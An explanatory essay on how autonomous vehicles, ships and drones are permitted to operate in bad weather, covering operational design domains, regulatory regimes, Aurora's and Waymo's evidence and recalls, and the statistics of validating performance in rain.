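The opportunity to act can be as short in an emergency as in war, even though no enemy is choosing the weather. On 30 September 2021, the uncrewed sailing vessel Saildrone SD 1045 entered Hurricane Sam in the Atlantic to collect data for the US National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA). It met winds above 120 miles per hour and waves of about 50 feet. It could not wait for calmer weather because its purpose was to measure how heat moves between the sea and a strong storm, in order to improve forecasts of how storms intensify.

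The vessel's weather limit was mainly physical. The wind's force on a sail rises with the square of the wind speed, so a wind of 120 miles per hour pushes four times as hard as one of 60. Instead of a sail, SD 1045 carried a wing that was shorter and stronger than usual. No official could waive the physical limit, but the operators could choose to risk the vessel. It had no crew, and other ships try to stay away from hurricanes, so few people other than its owners stood to lose much if it sank.

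A drone that looks for survivors over a flooded town may share the air with rescue helicopters. Part 107, the US rules for small drones, requires at least three miles of visibility and sets minimum distances from cloud, partly so that the pilot can see and avoid other aircraft. The Federal Aviation Administration can waive these limits if the applicant shows that the flight can be safe, and it has a faster process for emergencies such as search and rescue. A pilot flying under Part 107 can't ignore the limits just because someone on the ground needs help. Without permission, the pilot may break a rule only in an in-flight emergency, and only as far as necessary to deal with it.

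### Risk to the mission and risk to bystanders

Suppose a drone carrying a defibrillator has a 2% chance of failing to arrive in good weather and a 20% chance in a storm, and that one failure in ten is a crash. An ambulance is coming anyway, so a failed delivery does the patient little harm, and an 80% chance of early help is much better than none. The dispatcher should therefore accept the tenfold increase in the risk of failure.

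The risk to people below depends on the route. If one fall in 20 over a crowded square hits someone, but only one in 10,000 does along a river, the chances per flight are:

| Route | Good weather | Storm |
|---|---|---|
| Over the square | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 1,000 |
| Along the river | 1 in 5,000,000 | 1 in 500,000 |

The stormy flight along the river is 50 times safer for bystanders than the fair-weather flight over the square. The dispatcher can therefore accept much more risk to the mission without increasing the risk to the people in the square.

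The choice is harder if there is no river. Suppose early delivery raises the patient's chance of survival by 5 percentage points. The stormy flight over the square then saves 0.04 lives on average and kills at most about 0.001 bystanders, so flying is better if only lives are counted. But the people in the square get none of the benefit and haven't agreed to the risk, and the person estimating that risk is under pressure to launch. These are good reasons to set a separate limit on bystander risk in advance and to let someone other than the dispatcher decide whether to relax it.

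A 2026 Pentagon memorandum on weapons that shoot down drones makes a similar distinction between urgency and safety. It tells officials to treat delay as an operational risk, reuse earlier test data, and grant temporary or conditional approvals where testing indicates that the risk is low or manageable. But it does not authorise "compromises to public or Service member safety", according to a release reprinted by The St Kitts Nevis Observer as *Department of War Accelerates Counter-UAS Employment to Defend American Airspace Sovereignty*. *Hegseth issues 'corrected copy' of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance* (Vincent, 2026) reports that the defence secretary later issued a corrected version, so some of the terms may differ.

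The temptation to sacrifice bystanders' safety is stronger with an autonomous weapon, because a commander may value a military gain very highly and the people at risk may live on the other side of the front. Choosing an area without civilians and keeping the weapon's search short can protect bystanders, just as the river route protects the people in the square.

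## Who sets the permitted conditions, and how they are widened

A military commander can largely choose where and for how long a weapon searches, but the operator of a robotaxi or an autonomous ship shares that choice with the developer and a regulator. The developer declares the conditions the system is designed for, the regulator accepts or restricts them, and the operator decides each day which of the permitted conditions to operate in.

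Waymo both develops and operates its robotaxis. Waymo's *Advice Letter 0004* (2026) sets out the operational design domain (ODD) that California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) approved on 21 November 2025. The ODD covers city streets, rural roads and freeways, at all speed limits and all hours, in "all rain, fog, and other conditions". The only weather it excludes is widespread snow or ice on the road. Waymo may tighten the limits for some or all of its cars at certain times or in certain weather.

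The approved ODD is therefore much wider than the conditions in which Waymo chooses to run. Nothing in it required Waymo to stop for the rain that flooded San Francisco on 18 November 2026, apart from the restrictions on fast roads that the company adopted in the flood recall it reported to NHTSA. A wide ODD lets the operator respond to each storm without asking permission, but it leaves the regulator with no rain limit to enforce when the operator responds too late.

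### Describing the conditions

ISO 34503, an international standard from 2023, gives developers a common way to describe an ODD. It sorts conditions under three headings: scenery (roads and their surroundings), environmental conditions, and dynamic elements (traffic and the vehicle's own movement). Rain, wind, fog and light are environmental conditions, but flooding counts as scenery because it is a state of the road surface. A developer who works through the list has to decide separately how hard it may rain and how much water may lie on the road. Waymo's "all rain" covers only how hard it may rain.

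PAS 1883, an earlier British specification on which the standard builds, also classifies rain by its hourly rate. Light rain is below 2.5 millimetres an hour, moderate rain is up to 7.6, heavy rain up to 50 and violent rain up to 100, and anything above that is a cloudburst. On this scale, "all rain" includes downpours like the one in which Smith and colleagues' radar almost lost a target 175 metres away.

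For a learned component, the developer also needs training data from each of the listed conditions. *Data-centric Operational Design Domain Characterization for Machine Learning-based Aeronautical Products* (Kaakai, Adibhatla and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a component that helps an aircraft take off, at speeds up to Mach 0.4 and altitudes from 1,300 feet below sea level to 15,000 feet above it. In the example, there are too few recorded take-offs from below sea level to train on, so the engineers restrict the learned model to sea level and higher. The component keeps its wider domain, but the software around the model has to recognise a take-off from below sea level and handle it in some other way.

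A driverless car could use the same two-level arrangement. If its developer had thousands of hours of data from dry roads and only three hours from violent rain, the learned detector's domain could end at heavy rain. The car would still need a way to cope with violent rain, such as slowing down and parking, because a storm can arrive during a trip.

Kaakai and colleagues also describe "novelty" data, which lie within every declared range but would have been outside the domain if the developers had included a parameter they left out. For example, data from a flooded street are novelty data if the ODD lists the rain rate but not the depth of water. Developers can instead make the mistake of setting a range too narrowly. If they set the upper limit at Mach 0.4, which heavy cargo aircraft often exceed on take-off, they might discover only in service that their specification was missing a requirement.

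### Rules in California, in Europe and at sea

Manufacturers certify that their driverless cars meet US federal safety standards, without needing federal approval in advance. None of these standards sets a rain limit for driving software. NHTSA, the federal road safety regulator, can seek a recall if a defect appears later. Advance permission comes from the states, and California's rules are among the strictest.

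California's original 2018 deployment rules required applicants to name common conditions, such as snow, fog, black ice and wet roads, in which their vehicles could not operate reliably. The state adopted new rules on 28 April 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert, a database of technology regulation. According to the California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit*, the department can restrict how many vehicles a company runs, and where, how fast and in what weather they drive, when public safety requires it. Companies must also report how many miles their vehicles travel, a figure that earlier crash studies lacked.

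In California, a company has to test with a safety driver, then without one, before it can apply to deploy. Each phase requires 50,000 miles for light vehicles and 500,000 for heavy ones (Fredly, 2026, *California Approves Rules Allowing Automakers to Test, Deploy Heavy-Duty Autonomous Vehicles*). For light vehicles, the California DMV wants those miles driven "throughout the intended operational design domain". But 50,000 miles include little rare weather. If 1% of them are in heavy rain, the company drives only 500 miles in it, and completing those without a failure is still compatible with an average of one failure every 170 miles or so. The test can expose a car that can't handle heavy rain at all, but not one that fails in it every few thousand miles.

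European authorities approve a type of vehicle before it goes into service. United Nations Regulation 157 covers automated lane keeping with a driver as backup. It requires the manufacturer to explain how the system detects weather that shortens its sensors' range and how it responds, for example by slowing down, not switching on or handing control back to the driver. The authority assesses whether the response is adequate. EU Regulation 2022/1426 covers fully automated vehicles in defined areas or on defined routes. The manufacturer declares the ODD, including its weather conditions, and the vehicle must recognise the ODD's boundary and stop safely when it can't continue. Each member state still controls where these vehicles may operate.

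The International Maritime Organization's code for autonomous ships is voluntary for now, so it binds a ship only if the ship's flag state (the country that registers it) applies the code.

| | California and US federal rules | UN and EU rules | IMO code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who declares the conditions | Developer | Manufacturer | Ship's designers and owner |
| Who accepts them | California DMV, with no federal approval in advance | National approval authority | Flag state |
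| What the rules require on weather | Applicant states its limits and the DMV can add others | Vehicle detects weather it can't handle and responds safely | Design documents state limits such as wind speed and wave height |
| If conditions exceed the limits | Vehicle reaches a minimal risk condition | Handover to a driver, or a safe stop | Ship enters a fallback state |

None of these regimes sets one rain or wind limit for every machine, which is reasonable because the same rain can blind one set of sensors and barely affect another. As a result, though, regulators mostly judge the developer's documents and test process, and seldom have a measured failure rate for each kind of weather to compare with a threshold.

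### Aurora's driverless trucks

Aurora, which hauls freight without drivers in the southern United States, has widened its ODD in steps. It began driverless runs between Dallas and Houston in April 2025. Later software releases added night driving and then the route from Fort Worth to El Paso. On 11 February 2026 the company announced a fourth release, which it had validated for rain, fog and heavy wind. Aurora (2026) reports that bad weather constrained its driverless operations in Texas roughly 40% of the time in 2025. "Constrained" could include delayed or shortened runs as well as cancelled ones, so the trucks may not have been idle for all of that time.

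Aurora published two main pieces of evidence with the release. The first was a validation process of "over four million tests". The company did not break these down by weather or give failure rates. A test could be anything from a few simulated seconds to a long drive on a road, so the total is little evidence of how the system performs in rain.

The second was 250,000 driverless miles by January 2026 without a collision attributed to the Aurora Driver, the company's driving system. By the rule of three, that gives a 95% upper bound of 12 attributed collisions per million miles for all conditions combined. Aurora's *First Quarter 2026 Shareholder Letter* (2026) puts the total at 370,000 miles in April, still without an attributed collision, which lowers the bound to about 8 per million miles.

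Neither figure is a bound for rain. Aurora drove the first 250,000 miles before it announced the weather release, while bad weather still restricted its trucks, so most of those miles were probably dry. The miles also span several software versions. The count of "attributed" collisions leaves out those for which Aurora considers someone else responsible. Some of these could still depend on how the truck behaved, for example if it braked in fog for an obstacle that wasn't there and a car hit it from behind.

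Aurora may have better evidence from its supervised driving. Aurora's *Fourth Quarter 2025 Shareholder Letter* (2026) reports more than 4.5 million commercial miles by the end of January, most of them with a person ready to take over. If 5% of the total were on wet roads, the company would have about 225,000 wet miles, enough to reveal common problems. Aurora has not published the wet mileage or how often people took over.

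Aurora also hasn't said how heavy the rain can be before its system must stop operating. In May, it wrote that its next release would include validation in "more severe rain", so its February validation must have covered rain only up to some limit. If Aurora published that limit in millimetres per hour, a customer or regulator could compare it with a forecast.

A larger fleet would collect evidence much faster. Aurora expects to have more than 200 driverless trucks by the end of 2026, and some of its trucks already average over 225,000 miles a year. At that pace, 200 trucks would drive 45 million miles a year. If 5% of those miles were rainy, the whole fleet would have to operate in both wet and dry weather for about 16 months before it had driven the 3 million rainy miles that can support a claim of less than one failure per million miles.

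### Getting evidence about rain

A system that is kept out of the rain produces no evidence of how it performs in rain, and without that evidence there is no good reason to let it operate there. Developers try to solve this problem by testing in stages, each more realistic than the last and more dangerous if the software is bad.

On a closed track, a team can spray water on the road and send a dummy pedestrian across it without putting anyone at risk. It can also repeat hundreds of times a dangerous moment that might happen once a year on a public road. But 300 passes in a row are still consistent with a failure rate of up to 1% per encounter, and the tests cover only the hazards the team thought of. Sprayed water also doesn't reproduce other conditions of a storm, such as spray from other trucks, glare from wet headlights and an hour's dirt on the lenses.

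A simulator can run those 300 encounters in minutes and vary the rain, the light and the pedestrian's clothing. Its weakness is the weather model, since several published simulators leave radar unchanged in fog or rain. Engineers can check a simulator by reproducing their track tests in it. If the software misses 2% of dummies on the track and 1% in the simulator, the simulator is too easy by a factor of two for that rain and that dummy. The engineers still don't know how far off it is in heavier rain, which they usually simulate because they have no track tests of it.

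**Safety drivers.** Testing in real rain on public roads removes the doubts about realism, and a trained driver limits the danger. But when the driver takes over, nobody sees what would have happened otherwise. Suppose drivers take over 20 times in 100,000 rainy miles. Without them, the software's crash rate would have been 10 per million miles if one takeover prevented a crash, and 100 if ten did. Engineers can estimate how many did by replaying each takeover in a simulator, but the answer then depends on the simulator again. Drivers may also react more slowly to a failure after watching the software succeed for weeks.

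The last stage is to run without a driver in light rain, then moderate, then heavy. Each step is small, and the failures that occur are real. The method assumes that problems in heavy rain will show early signs in light rain. With learned software they don't always, as *GSRAIN* showed in simulated rain. Some hazards, such as standing water, are absent from light rain.

A rule that trucks may drive in nothing heavier than light rain is also hard to follow on a long route. Aurora's run between Fort Worth and Phoenix is about 1,000 miles, or nearly 17 hours at 60 miles per hour. A truck that leaves in drizzle may reach a thunderstorm in another state ten hours later, so the operator needs either safe places for it to stop or enough evidence that it can drive safely in heavy rain.

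The stages work best together because their weaknesses differ. Track tests can check the simulator, the simulator can help judge the takeovers, and operating in light rain can show whether either missed something. Even together, they can't provide a failure rate for driverless trucks in heavy rain, so somebody has to approve the first driverless miles in those conditions on incomplete evidence. Starting with a few trucks can limit the damage.

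### Waymo's freeway closures

When a system fails after its permitted conditions have been widened, the usual response is to narrow them again. Waymo's experience with closed freeway lanes shows how hard it can be to narrow them by the right amount.

The first failures came in April 2026. Waymo's report to NHTSA on recall 26E035 describes six events, one on 11 April and five on 19 April, in which cars in Phoenix drove past ramp closure signs into planned construction zones. The company restricted freeway driving until it had improved how its cars handled closures. On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into lanes with active construction. Waymo restricted freeway driving again, began installing new software on 16 June and returned to freeways later that month.

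Rivers (2026), in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*, reports from the documents for a new recall, 26E086, that Waymo's cars were involved in eight closed-lane incidents between 1 October and 6 November. Waymo changed the scope of its cars' operation on 6 November to keep them away from closed lanes, according to *Taxi không người lái lại mắc 2 lỗi an toàn lớn*, an account of the filing in the Vietnamese newspaper Tiền Phong. But three more cars entered closed lanes on 9 November. The company added restrictions on 10 and 11 November, and by the 11th all 4,488 cars had the interim remedy, which Rivers describes as removing their ability to use freeways.

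California's DMV barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways on 11 November and announced the decision on 17 November. It called the cars "an imminent hazard to public safety" because they had repeatedly entered active construction zones, according to CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents*. Waymo then stopped freeway trips in its other markets too. It filed a recall on 19 November and was still working on a permanent remedy, according to The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control*. Waymo reported no collisions or injuries from the incidents involving closed lanes.

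The regulator's dates differ from the recall's. According to The Straits Times' *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways*, the DMV cited three cars that entered a construction zone on 5 November and another that tried to pass Highway Patrol vehicles on the 6th. The DMV did not mention the 9th. The three cars on the 5th may be among the recall's first eight, which would make the three on the 9th a separate event, but this is unclear from the published accounts.

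The failures came in clusters, with five on one day in April, seven on one day in May and three on 9 November. The eight entries in the 37 days to 6 November average about one every five days. If they were independent, three in one day would happen about once in 700 days. More likely, several cars met the same closure, or similar ones, and made the same mistake. It is therefore better to count the closures that cars handled badly than to count the cars, and to divide by the number of closures they met. Neither the recall report on the spring failures nor the accounts of 26E086 give that number, so the failure rate per closure is unknown.

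Like Waymo's flood restrictions, a partial freeway restriction works only if the operator knows where the danger will be. Highway agencies often announce planned roadworks, which a company can add to its map. But police don't announce rolling roadblocks, and road crews can move their cones during the night. Waymo has not explained why its change on 6 November failed, but plausibly it didn't know about all the closures. Keeping its cars off every freeway avoids the problem but also prevents many trips that would have been safe.

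The ban also makes it harder for Waymo to gather the evidence needed to lift it. It lasts until the company shows the DMV that its corrections work, but it covers driverless testing as well as passenger service. Waymo told CBS News that it would continue freeway tests with specialists behind the wheel, so the evidence will have the usual weakness of supervised driving, which is that a specialist might sometimes take over before the software fails. If the new software fails at one closure in 1,000, the cars would have to pass about 3,000 closures without intervention to have a 95% chance of failing at least once.

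### Widening too early or too late

The pressure to widen permitted conditions early is mainly financial. Aurora had revenue of $3 million in 2025 and used $581 million of cash in its operations. It expects 200 trucks to bring in about $80 million a year, or $400,000 each. If bad weather cut that by 40%, Aurora would lose $32 million a year in revenue. The company also tells investors in advance what each release will add, so if a team finds a problem in severe rain a week before a release, delaying it would disappoint investors and customers. There is no public evidence that Aurora has released anything too early, but given its finances, outsiders have reason to want the failure rates as well as the announcements.

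Widening the permitted conditions too late also does harm, which is harder to see. Human drivers may carry the freight in the meantime, as they may carry passengers when a robotaxi service is paused. If those drivers are less safe than the software, nobody will connect the extra crashes with the delay.

An invented example shows how the two risks compare. A fleet could carry freight over 2 million rainy miles a year, on which human drivers would have two crashes per million miles. The software is probably better, at one crash per million, but there is a 20% chance that it has a hidden fault in rain and crashes ten times per million. The company can keep it out of the rain, send it out everywhere, or try it on a tenth of the miles and continue only if that trial passes without a crash:

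| Policy | Crashes in the year if the software is good | If it is bad | Expected crashes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leave the rainy miles to human drivers | 4.0 | 4.0 | 4.0 |
| Widen at once | 2.0 | 20.0 | 5.6 |
| Try a tenth first | 2.3 | 7.5 | 3.4 |

The trial is the best option here, even though it stops good software by chance 18% of the time and lets bad software through 14% of the time. If the probability of a hidden fault is below about 2.6%, the company would do better to widen the permitted conditions at once. If it is above about 32%, the company should keep the software out of the rain and go back to tracks, simulators and safety drivers. The trial also has to include the kind of rain that triggers the fault. If the fault appears only in cloudbursts and the trial takes place in a month of drizzle, a perfect result is almost no evidence that the fault is absent.
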